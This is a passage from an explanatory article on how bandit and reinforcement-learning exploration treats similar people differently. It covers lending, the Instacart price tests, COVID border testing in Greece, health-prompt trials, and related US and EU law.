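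A fixed assignment can also respond to new evidence. *Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, 2018) studies many learners that act simultaneously and share their data. Each learner keeps one random seed and chooses actions based on that seed and the latest evidence. A lender that uses Thompson sampling could similarly give each customer a permanent random percentile instead of a fresh draw. When 8 of 10 similar borrowers have repaid, it would refuse customers below the 31st percentile. After 80 of 100 have repaid, it would refuse only those below about the 1.4th. The lender would refuse a customer at the 20th percentile at first and approve them later, solely because of the new evidence.

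### Drawing by week or by branch

The lender can draw once for each week or each branch, as a compromise between one permanent threshold and a new draw for every applicant. A and B then get the same answer if they apply in the same week at the same branch, provided the lender waits until the end of the week to update its estimates. Otherwise a default by A could still change B's answer. Waiting may do little harm. *The Externalities of Exploration and How Data Diversity Helps Exploitation* (Raghavan, Slivkins and colleagues, 2018) points out that in busy systems, new data usually reach the learner after a substantial delay anyway.

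Robotics researchers face the same choice between consistency and variety. Parameter-based exploration, as in *Parameter Space Noise for Exploration* (2017), uses one draw of noise for a whole run, but *Smooth Exploration for Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that this limits exploration if the run is long. Its method instead draws new noise every n steps. Setting n = 1 gives ordinary step-by-step noise, and larger values give more consistency and less variety.

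Drawing by period gives the lender fewer independent trials. If each week has a 10% chance of being chosen as one in which the lender approves doubtful applicants, there is a 25% chance that it tests nobody in a 13-week quarter. Borrowers from the same week may also resemble one another, for example because they all took out loans just before a local factory closed. If a week has 200 borrowers and the correlation between their outcomes is only 0.02, then by the standard formula for grouped samples they provide about as much information as 40 unrelated borrowers.

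Consistent exploration also slows learning when the lender has several options to test and results arrive slowly. In an example by Dimakopoulou and Van Roy, each learner commits to one of several paths and sees a reward only at the end. A UCB-style method sends every learner down the most uncertain path, so adding learners hardly helps. *Scalable Coordinated Exploration in Concurrent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a similar result for a simulated task in which learners balance a pole on a cart. As the number of learners grew, those with individual seeds soon earned high rewards, while a method that made them all explore alike improved much more slowly or not at all. A lender with three untested kinds of loan could reduce this delay by assigning each kind to different branches. A and B would then be treated alike if they applied at the same branch, but perhaps not if they applied at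 different ones.

When one person faces a series of decisions, keeping the same random draw throughout can also help the learner. Dimakopoulou and Van Roy describe a chain of states with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. A learner that draws new beliefs at every step may head left and then turn back before it has learned anything.

### A lottery near the cut-off

Another approach is to limit who faces a lottery. In a *tie-breaker design*, people with high scores always get the treatment, people with low scores never do, and those in between have an even chance of getting it. Identical people outside the middle group therefore always get the same decision. *Optimizing the tie-breaker regression discontinuity design* (Owen and Varian, 2018) mentions a study of student aid in Nebraska that worked this way.

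The tie-breaker design is a compromise between a full trial and a fixed cut-off. With a fixed cut-off, researchers can compare people just above it with people just below, but *Kernel regression analysis of tie-breaker designs* (2021) notes that these estimates have very high variance. A full trial is much more informative but ignores what the organiser already knows about who benefits most.

Owen and Varian calculate the gain in information for a simple case. Half of the people get the treatment, and its effect changes in a straight line with their rank. If a share Δ of the people are in the lottery, the data are

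1 + 3Δ²(2 − Δ²)

times as informative about the treatment's effect as data from a fixed cut-off. In the same model, the lottery gives up a share Δ² of the benefit of choosing people by rank.

| Share of people in the lottery | Information compared with a fixed cut-off | Benefit of choosing by rank that is lost | Average disagreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.24 | 4% | 0.10 |
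| 0.5 | 2.31 | 25% | 0.25 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 100% | 0.50 |

A small lottery costs little but also teaches little. Owen and Varian suggest choosing the smallest one that gives enough precision.

The design breaks the Lipschitz condition because chances jump by 50 percentage points at each edge of the middle group. A gradual slope would avoid these jumps. In Owen and Varian's model, a symmetrical slope offers the same trade-off between information and benefit as the three-level design, so the lender could satisfy the condition without a further loss. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) finds that other designs can be much better than the three-level one when scores are not symmetrically distributed or the organiser cannot treat half the people.

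These calculations assume that the organiser sees results for everyone. A university can follow students who missed out on a scholarship, but a lender cannot follow applicants it refuses.

### Floors and trial loans

The floor that Yang and colleagues propose adapts the tie-breaker design to this one-sided case. To set it, the lender estimates the distribution of defaulters' scores and picks a reference point in that distribution. The floor is as many percentiles below the reference point as the cut-off is above it. If the cut-off is at the 80th percentile and the reference point is at the 60th, the floor is at the 40th. Moving the reference point to the 50th percentile lowers the floor to the 20th and exposes many more people to the lottery.

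The lender also uses the reference point to correct its estimate. If the estimate is right, half of the defaulters between the floor and the cut-off should have scores below the reference point. If more than half do, the lender lowers its estimate. Yang and colleagues prove that this eventually removes the initial error when the distribution has a single peak and the cut-off lies between the reference points for good and bad borrowers.

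In the simulations, exploring without a floor corrected the estimates fastest and led to the fewest wrong decisions. When mistakes far from the cut-off counted much more, the order reversed and the highest floor did best. A high floor therefore suits a lender whose worst risks are also its most expensive ones. A lower floor led to more bad loans during exploration but fewer refusals of good borrowers afterwards.

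They also tested the method on the Adult dataset of 48,842 census records, predicting who earned more than $50,000. The algorithm started with a biased estimate from 2.5% of the records, and the rest arrived one at a time. It corrected its estimates for all groups except high earners who were not white, of whom there were only 1,080. Adding artificial records for that group removed the remaining error. Results on 174,048 credit score records and 1,664,500 newer census records were similar. These tests measured accuracy and group fairness but not how often identical people got different decisions.

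Trial loans reduce the difference between winning and losing the draw. In simulations where half of bad borrowers repaid a small loan, Yang and colleagues found that trial loans corrected the estimates more slowly than full loans but cost less in total. If full loans to everyone would lose money overall, their proof that trial loans cost less applies only when fewer applicants arrive after the exploration than during it. This condition is usually not met, because a lender usually explores for the benefit of a larger number of later applicants.

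Trial loans can even remove the need for a lottery. The same proof assumes that everyone between the floor and the cut-off gets one, so A and B would always be treated the same under a fixed policy. Cautious Fair Exploration also gives everyone the same small loan. This consistency requires the lender to make more trial loans.

### Relying on the variety of applicants

A lender that never deliberately explores gives A and B the same answer at any given moment. It can get stuck on a bad policy, but *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits* (Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi, 2017) shows that variety among applicants can provide enough information to prevent this.

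Suppose one medicine works better for younger patients and another for older ones. A greedy rule gives each patient the medicine that currently looks better for them. Because patients vary, both medicines reach many different people, and the estimates for both improve. Under the condition behind this, *covariate diversity*, people on each side of any straight boundary through the middle of the population vary in every characteristic. If this condition holds, there are two actions with linear rewards, and a standard assumption limits near-ties, the greedy rule's regret grows only with the logarithm of the number of decisions, which is the best rate any algorithm can achieve.

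Raghavan and colleagues prove a related result for a greedy rule that updates in batches. If people's characteristics vary slightly at random, the rule's regret is close to the lowest that any algorithm could achieve on the same problem, and grows no faster than about T^(1/3), where T is the number of decisions. For a million decisions this is about 100, ignoring constants and logarithms. They describe exploration as a burden that future users impose on the current one, and the greedy rule removes that burden.

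Exploration can also shift burdens between groups. Raghavan and colleagues construct a case in which a UCB-style algorithm serves a minority much worse when it also learns from the majority than when it learns from the minority alone. In a slightly different case, the majority's data help. No algorithm can always match the better of the two results, with or without the majority's data, but the problem almost disappears when the algorithm uses the greedy rule and people are varied enough.

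The condition excludes many ordinary models, including any whose reward formula has a constant term, which lets one action be better for everyone by the same amount. Bastani and colleagues simulated 1,000 problems with 10,000 decisions each. The greedy rule did best when the condition held, but after they added a constant term, its average regret grew in proportion to the number of decisions. Lending models normally need such a term to represent the overall repayment rate.

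Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) explain in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* when a greedy learner can get stuck. Suppose a short loan earns 0.10 on average and a long loan earns 0.15, but a few early defaults make the long loan look worth only 0.05. The lender then offers only short loans, which earn 0.10 as expected, so it never sees evidence of its mistake. The paper calls this false picture a *decoy* and proves that, if the learner's assumptions allow one, the learner has some chance, possibly very small, of getting stuck for ever. If the assumptions rule out decoys, the problem is so easy that any reasonable algorithm would succeed. When people vary, the greedy rule works for linear rewards but fails in almost every case where the learner assumes only that similar people have similar results.

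Bastani and colleagues propose *Greedy-First*, an algorithm that starts without exploring and checks whether the people who received each action are varied enough. If they are not, it switches to an algorithm that explores. In the simulations with a constant term, it switched in 69 of 1,000 runs when the other algorithms had correct prior information, and in 139 when they did not. A switch gives the designer a clear point to justify exploration or abandon an action.

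Tests on medical data show why average performance can mislead. The greedy rule did well on two datasets and got stuck on a third. On a fourth, about doses of the blood thinner warfarin, it had the lowest regret of all the algorithms although it never gave anyone the high dose. It treated identical patients identically, but every patient who needed the high dose got the wrong one. Few patients needed it, so these errors hardly affected the total regret.

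### Learning before the first decision

A lender can also explore less if it starts with useful data. Bastani and colleagues give a lower bound on the probability that a greedy rule succeeds. This bound is higher when each action has more random initial trials, when results are less noisy, and when the good actions are better than the others by a wider margin.

Most past lending data leave out the people the old policy refused and do not come from random trials. Yang and colleagues prove that a lender that starts with such data and never explores keeps overestimating the scores of both good and bad borrowers. A lender can run the risky trials on simulated applicants instead of real ones, but the simulation's designer still has to assume how people below the old cut-off would repay.

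Past random decisions are more useful if the lender recorded their probabilities. Suppose an earlier policy approved doubtful applicants with probability 0.1. Of 1,000 such applicants, it approved 100, and 75 of them repaid. With c at 0.7, those loans earned 75 × 0.3 − 25 × 0.7 = 5. Each approved applicant represents ten applicants, so the lender can estimate that approving all 1,000 would have earned 50. This requires no new approvals, but the estimate is rough, with a standard error of about 44.

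This calculation divides by the old probability, so it cannot work for people who had no chance of a loan. Owen and Varian note that replacing chances of 0 and 1 with ε and 1 − ε would allow a similar analysis of a tie-breaker design, though everyone would then face a small risk of a random decision.

### Recording the odds

If the lender logs the probability of each decision, an auditor can distinguish bad luck from unequal treatment. The lender should also record which version of the policy was in use. In the table below, the two applicants in each pair have identical files.

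| Pair | Logged chances of approval | Decisions | What the auditor can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 and 0.90, same policy | Approved, refused | Compatible with fair draws, which differ 18% of the time |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.10, same policy | Approved, refused | Unequal treatment |
| 3 | 0.90 and 0.10, same policy | Both approved | Unequal treatment, although the results match |
| 4 | 0.69 on Monday and 0.98 on Friday | Refused, approved | An update changed the odds, so the auditor should check what the lender learned in between |

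Without the log, pairs 1 and 2 look the same and pair 3 looks fair.

The auditor must also check that the decisions follow the logged odds. Suppose there are 200 pairs like the first one, each with one applicant from group 1 and one from group 2. If the draws follow the logged odds, the two applicants should get different decisions in about 36 pairs, and each group should get the better decision in about half of those. Suppose group 1 gets the better decision in 28 of the 36. A split at least that uneven, in either direction, would happen by chance in only about one audit in 840, so probably either the random numbers are faulty or somebody is overriding them.

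The lender can make this check much simpler by using one shared threshold each day. Identical files must then get the same decision on the same day, so B would need only A's result to prove the lender had broken its rule.

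## Exploration on people in prices, credit, border checks and health

### Grocery prices on Instacart

An auditor with no access to a company's logs can look for inconsistency by having many people make the same request at the same moment. In September 2025, volunteers did this on Instacart, an American grocery delivery platform. Groundwork Collaborative, an economic think tank, organised the tests with the consumer group Consumer Reports and the news organisation More Perfect Union. In each of five tests, the volunteers chose the same Safeway or Target store and put the same 18 to 20 items in their online baskets at the same time, without buying them. In total, 437 people sent in their prices, but many submissions were incomplete or showed the wrong product, so the researchers analysed 193.

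They found that 74% of the items had more than one price, and some had five. For those items, the lowest and highest prices differed by 13% on average and by 23% at most. At a Safeway in Seattle, a box of crackers cost $3.99 for 8% of shoppers, $4.31 for another 8%, $4.69 for 22% and $4.89 for 62%. The disagreement rate was 1 − (0.08² + 0.08² + 0.22² + 0.62²), or about 0.55. Two shoppers picked at random would have seen prices 24 cents apart on average.

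The prices came from experiments that used software called Eversight, which Instacart bought in 2022. Instacart replied that these were short-term tests of how sensitive shoppers in general are to prices. It said it assigned customers to groups at random, by product category and store, and showed some of them slightly more than the earlier price and others slightly less. It denied using any personal data. The volunteers' results fit this account, since Groundwork Collaborative found no meaningful differences in prices by age, race, gender or income. But 193 volunteers across five stores are too few to rule out a weak link between prices and these traits.

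The draw seems to have covered many items at once. At a Target in Saint Paul, nearly every shopper fell into one of seven groups, and everyone in a group saw the same price for every item. Separate draws for each item would hardly ever have produced two matching baskets. A shared draw costs an unlucky shopper more. Suppose each of 20 items costs either 20 cents more or 20 cents less than usual. With separate draws, the differences mostly cancel out, and the total is typically about 90 cents away from normal. If one draw raises or lowers all the prices together, the total is always $4 away.

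The cost to shoppers is harder to estimate. Basket totals varied by about 7%, and Groundwork Collaborative calculated that this could cost a household of four $1,200 a year. That figure assumes the household is in an expensive group all year, and Instacart reasonably objected to extrapolating that far from short tests. The estimate also depends on what the normal price would have been. Most shoppers at the Seattle store saw the highest price for crackers. If that was the normal price, the experiment overcharged nobody and gave the other 38% a discount.

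Instacart's *Empowering world class brands and retailers*, a page that advertises Eversight to shops, says shoppers "are not aware that they're in an experiment" and calls the price changes negligible.

Eversight learned from its experiments, but there is no good evidence that they worked like a bandit algorithm. The advertising page describes continuous experiments that the software designs, runs and evaluates, with prices moving within ranges that the retailer sets. *Adaptive experimentation and optimization in automated promotional testing* (Moran and Montero, 2019), an Eversight patent, describes trying promotions on small groups and using the responses to design one for the general public. Results from one test could therefore shape later prices, but a bandit algorithm would also change the odds of each price as sales came in. Instacart describes ordinary A/B tests, which normally keep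 the odds fixed. The volunteers' screenshots cannot show whether the odds changed, because each test captured a single moment. The case is therefore evidence of how people respond to random differences, but it does not show how a reinforcement learner behaves.

*Full list of companies FTC probing over "personalized pricing"* (James, 2026) reports a survey of 2,240 American adults in which 72% of those who had used Instacart in the past year did not want it to charge users different prices for any reason. The survey took place in September 2025, before the findings appeared, so the publicity cannot explain the answer. On 22 December 2025, about two weeks after publication, Instacart ended all tests of item prices. It promised that two families who shop for the same items at the same time from the same store will see the same prices. This promise is an ex post rule, but prices can still differ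 between stores, and Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* notes that retailers and food brands may still test discounts on the platform.

Companies can test prices without treating customers differently. Cooprider and Nassiri write in *Science of Experimentation at Amazon* that Amazon randomises products instead of people. Some products get the new pricing policy while others keep the old one, so A and B see the same price for the same product at any moment. The drawback is that products differ from one another more than two random groups of shoppers do. A price cut on one brand of coffee can also take sales from another brand in the comparison group, which makes the cut look more effective than it was.

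American regulators have concentrated on a different practice, *personalised pricing*, in which a company sets each customer's price using data about that customer. *FTC launches inquiry into Instacart's AI-led pricing tool* (Vimal, 2025) cites a Reuters story that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, demanded information about Eversight in December 2025. On 28 October 2026 the FTC (2026) opened a wider inquiry, ordering nine companies, including Instacart, Uber and Walmart, to explain how they set prices. James notes that the companies have 45 days to reply and that the orders are not a finding of wrongdoing. The FTC had already proposed an enforcement policy in August. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) summarises the policy as a duty of disclosure, not a ban, under which a company should clearly tell customers when it uses personal data to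 set prices in a way they would not expect.

Several states have gone further. Maryland's ban on surveillance pricing by grocery shops and delivery services took effect on 1 October 2026 (National Law Review, *Maryland Enacts First-of-its-Kind Ban on Surveillance Pricing for Grocery Sales*, 2026). New Jersey's governor signed a ban on 23 July (ABC7 New York, *New law aims to make groceries more affordable in New Jersey*, 2026), and New York City's council approved one in November (Berthiaume, *New York City bans surveillance pricing*, 2026).

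These laws are mainly about personal data, and a purely random price uses none, so a shop could probably repeat the Instacart tests under most of them. Maryland may be an exception, because the governor's office says the state's law also covers "dynamic pricing", although Instacart denies that its tests were dynamic. New York's disclosure law, in force since November 2025, also applies only when a company uses personal data, so it would not require a shop to tell anyone that its prices were random. Survey respondents objected to any difference in price, whatever the reason, but these laws do not ban all differences.

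New York State's legislature passed a wider bill in June 2026 and sent it to the governor. Godoy (2026), in *New York passes bill banning prices based on personal data*, reports that it would forbid prices based on data traceable to a person or their device. A shop that wants to show a customer the same random price on every visit has to link that price to an account or a phone, which a court might count as using traceable data. Drawing a new random price on every visit would need no such link, so the bill could restrict the more consistent experiment more.

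### Loans and the duty to give reasons

Losing a random draw for a loan can matter far more than paying 24 cents extra for crackers. In *Expanding Credit Access*, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied the effects of such a draw at a South African lender that charged about 200% annual interest. The lender randomly chose 325 of 787 narrowly rejected applicants for approval. When researchers interviewed the applicants some months later, those chosen were more likely to have kept their jobs and less likely to have gone hungry. The study also found some evidence that the loans were profitable.

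The people who lost that draw missed something valuable, but they were no worse off than under the lender's normal policy, which had already turned them down. Both the lender and the borrowers carried the risk of default, since a bad loan at 200% interest can seriously harm a borrower. Although this was a single trial and not a system that kept learning, it supports Kilbertus and colleagues' worry about fixed cut-offs, because the old cut-off had excluded people who could repay.

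In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an applicant to send a notice within 30 days of a completed application. The notice must either give the principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. The reasons must be specific, so the lender cannot merely cite its internal policies or say that the applicant's score was too low. The official commentary adds that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. The sample form lists reasons such as insufficient income and leaves a space for others, but does not list a random draw.

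Suppose the lender normally refuses applicants with the same file as A and B, but approves one in ten of them at random to learn who repays. A is approved and B is refused. "Insufficient income" is a true reason for B's refusal if a higher income would have got B the loan without the draw. But it is incomplete, because A has the same income and was approved. An accurate notice would include both the low income and the fact that the lender approves a random tenth of such applicants. B could then try to raise their income, and would understand why A got a loan.

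An epsilon-greedy lender cannot give such a notice when it randomly refuses someone who looks like a good risk. Nothing in the application justifies the refusal, so "insufficient income" would be false. "Refused at random for research" would be true and specific, but it gives the applicant nothing to correct and closely resembles citing internal policy, which Regulation B does not accept as a reason. The regulation does not mention random refusals, so a lender that made them would be taking a legal risk.

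Thompson sampling can also refuse someone whose estimated chance of repaying is above the lender's cutoff, because the lender has too little data on similar borrowers. The closest reason on the form, "limited credit experience", refers to the applicant's own history, but B may have borrowed and repaid for twenty years.

Regulation B therefore makes it much easier to explore by approving extra people than by refusing people at random. The fairness arguments also supported extra approvals over random refusals.

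The duty to give reasons does little to reveal differences in treatment that come from updates. If a lender using UCB approves A on Monday and refuses B on Tuesday because A has defaulted, it can tell B that the reason was income. The commentary doesn't require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. B's notice would be accurate, but it wouldn't show that the same income had been enough a day earlier.

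These duties remain in place in late 2026. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which writes Regulation B, proposed large changes to it in November 2025, but on other matters, such as whether lenders are liable for policies that unintentionally harm a group.

European law also limits exploration, by restricting which loans a lender can grant. The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive has applied since 20 November 2026, and it allows a lender to grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed. A lender that needs 70% of its loans repaid might want to test people whose estimated chance of repaying is 60%. It could argue that 60% counts as likely, but could hardly argue the same for 30%, so the directive works much like the floor in Yang and colleagues' model. The directive also gives applicants a right to an explanation and a human review when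 the assessment is automated. A reviewer who finds that B lost a draw would have to decide whether to uphold the result, and if everyone who complains gets a loan, the lender learns little from the draw.

### Travellers at the Greek border

When Greece reopened its borders in the summer of 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic, it had far fewer tests than arrivals, so it used a bandit algorithm called Eva to choose which travellers to test. Eva ran at all 40 points of entry from August to November. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues (2021) describe the system in *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning*.

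Travellers filled in a form before arrival with details such as their age, gender and place of origin. Eva used recent test results to sort them into types and estimate each type's infection rate. There were too few tests for everybody, so Eva then set how many each type would get at each border post. In bandit terms, the types were the arms and a detected infection was the reward.

To explore, Eva gave some of its tests to types whose infection rates were uncertain. Like UCB, it ranked types by a score that was higher when the estimate was less certain. Laboratory results took a day or two, and an ordinary algorithm would have kept sending tests to the same uncertain type until they arrived, because its estimate would not have changed. Eva instead counted the tests it had already ordered as information on the way, which lowered that type's score and left tests for other types.

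Travellers could therefore face more tests because Eva had little data on people like them, not because they were more likely to be infected. If two types each have an estimated infection rate of 0.2%, one based on 5,000 tests and the other on 50, the second gets more tests. Eva could not distinguish between travellers of the same type, so it had to choose among them arbitrarily. If a type had 200 arrivals and 40 tests, each traveller had a 20% chance of being tested, and for any two travellers there was a 32% chance that only one was tested.

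Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have with the same number of tests, and two to four times as many in the busiest weeks. It found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as policies that chose travellers by published statistics from their home countries, such as cases per head, would have. Nobody ran these alternatives at the border. The researchers estimated what random testing would have found by reweighting Eva's results, as a lender can do with the probabilities it logged.

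These gains are large, but they don't all come from exploration. Eva also targeted tests better because it used fresh data on the travellers themselves, and a purely greedy version would have had some of that benefit too. Neither comparison separates the two effects. The case for exploring is still strong because infection rates kept changing, so a type of traveller that Eva stopped testing could have become the most infected without anyone noticing.

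Testing burdened a traveller little compared with being refused a loan. Selected travellers lost some time and had an uncomfortable swab, and those who tested positive had to isolate. Testing mostly benefited other people, though infected travellers also gained by finding out. The results could also affect everyone travelling from a country, because Greece used them to help decide who needed a negative test before setting off.

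Nobody asked the travellers to consent to an experiment. The form produced a code, which border staff scanned to see whether the person needed a test. Travellers could learn that they had been selected, but not whether Eva had selected them because it estimated that they were a risk or to collect more data on their type. The legal basis was public health, and the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, allows authorities to process health data for that purpose without consent. Because of the law, the researchers kept the form short to protect privacy, although more personal details might have improved the predictions.

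### Phone prompts in health trials

Medical researchers who use reinforcement learning on people work under much stricter rules, even when the decision is only whether to send a message. They usually run a *micro-randomised trial*, in which each person is randomised many times, often several times a day. In HeartSteps, the best-known example, participants volunteered, signed consent forms and could leave.

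A single prompt is a small burden on the user, but it can make later prompts less effective. Klasnja, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Efficacy of Contextually Tailored Suggestions for Physical Activity*, studied 44 people using an early version of HeartSteps, which sent suggestions with fixed odds. At the start, a suggestion raised the number of steps in the next half-hour by 66%. By the 28th day it had almost no effect. If A has had many prompts through bad luck in the draws, A may have stopped paying attention by the time the learner has identified when prompts help.

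*A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm in an Oral Health Clinical Trial* (Trella, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Oralytics, a later trial that used reinforcement learning to encourage people at risk of dental disease to brush their teeth. Twice a day for ten weeks, the algorithm decided whether to send each of the 79 participants a prompt. HeartSteps learned separately about each user, but Oralytics pooled everyone's data and updated its policy once a week. Pooling makes learning faster and prevents participants' policies from diverging by chance. It also means that one participant's brushing can change another's odds of getting a prompt, and that someone who joins late gets a policy based on more data than someone who joined at the start.

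Oralytics kept the probability of a prompt between 0.2 and 0.8, as HeartSteps did. This practice, called *clipping*, preserves the randomness researchers need for their analysis and stops the learner from settling on one action too early. It also helps with consent, because the international guideline on good practice in drug trials asks researchers to tell participants the probability of each treatment. Researchers can't state that probability in advance for an unrestricted Thompson sampler, but with clipping they can promise that the chance of a prompt will always be between 20% and 80%.

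Clipping stops treatment from ever becoming fully consistent, so it matters whether the limits need to be that tight. In *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics*, Li, Mintz and colleagues (2025) adapt Thompson sampling to prompts that lose their effect with repeated use and regain it after a rest. Without clipping, their algorithm's regret grows no faster than T^(3/4). They then work out how low the minimum probability can go while the trial keeps enough *statistical power*, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. A trial with more participants needs less exploration on each of them to reach the same power.

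The standard formula for comparing two averages shows why. Suppose a prompt improves the outcome by a tenth of a standard deviation, the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this, and the learner always uses its lowest allowed probability, p. If all decisions are independent, the number of decisions multiplied by p(1 − p) must be at least 785. With 100 decisions per person, this gives the following limits.

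| Participants | Lowest permissible chance of a prompt | Disagreement rate at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| 80 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Doubling the number of participants halves the disagreement rate that the trial needs. With fewer than 32 people, even a coin toss for every prompt would not be enough. By the same formula, the 11,060 decisions in Oralytics would have allowed a limit of about 0.08 instead of 0.2. That figure is too optimistic, because one person's decisions are not independent of each other and researchers usually want to know both whether a prompt works and when. Still, designers of large trials should probably calculate their limits rather than copy 0.2 from smaller ones.

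Li and colleagues tested the approach on data from two earlier trials, one on physical activity and one on bipolar disorder. Their algorithm had lower regret than existing methods, and clipping kept statistical power high without adding much regret. They also suggest different limits when one action carries more risk or burden than another. For example, a trial could cap the probability of an intrusive prompt at 0.3 and that of a milder one at 0.8.

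American rules on consent and ethical review cover research that the federal government conducts or funds, and many universities apply them more widely. They generally do not cover a company that tests its own prices. The trial of toothbrushing reminders therefore had a consent form and review by an ethics board, while the Instacart tests, which produced a 23% difference in the price of food, had neither. This difference in oversight has little to do with the size of the harm.

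### Testing rules in the European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act is unusual in having rules for testing AI systems on people that apply regardless of who funds the research. The rules cover systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing creditworthiness and assessing whether a person entering at a border poses a health risk. They therefore cover a lender's scoring model and would probably cover a new version of Eva. Grocery pricing is not on the list, and an app that sends exercise prompts usually isn't either.

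A developer that wants to test a listed system in real conditions, outside the supervised schemes that the Act calls sandboxes, must send a plan to the national authority and get its approval. In most cases, the plan counts as approved if the authority doesn't reply within 30 days. The test must be registered and can last up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. Before taking part, people must be told the test's purpose, its duration and any likely inconvenience, and must give informed consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason or being disadvantaged, and they can ask the developer to delete their data. It must also be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

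Some of these conditions don't suit exploration well. A lender learns from repayment, and many loans run for several years, so a test of six or even twelve months would show only the early defaults. The lender can reverse a refusal the next day, but it can't easily take back money that a borrower has spent. Requiring consent would also change who is in the data, since people who agree to a test may repay differently from people who decline.

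The bigger gap is that the rules cover only temporary tests before a product goes on the market. A lender that keeps exploring after launch is no longer testing its product, so the consent requirement does not apply and the lender has to meet the Act's general duties for high-risk systems instead. One of these duties requires developers of systems that keep learning after launch to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later decisions. A fixed cut-off that never produces data on refused applicants is an example of such a loop, so this duty could be a reason to explore. But the Act does not specify how much randomness an applicant has to accept for this.

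The original Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for both the testing rules and the duties on listed high-risk systems. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's member states and Parliament agreed to postpone those duties to 2 December 2027, but they did not postpone the chapter that contains the testing rules.

For exploration in lending, the most important condition is that applicants can decline the test and still get whatever the lender's ordinary policy would give them. If the test approves a random tenth of the people whom the lender would otherwise refuse, those people lose nothing by joining, and each has a one-in-ten chance of a loan. If it randomly refuses people whom the lender would otherwise approve, anyone who understands the offer and expects to qualify will decline.
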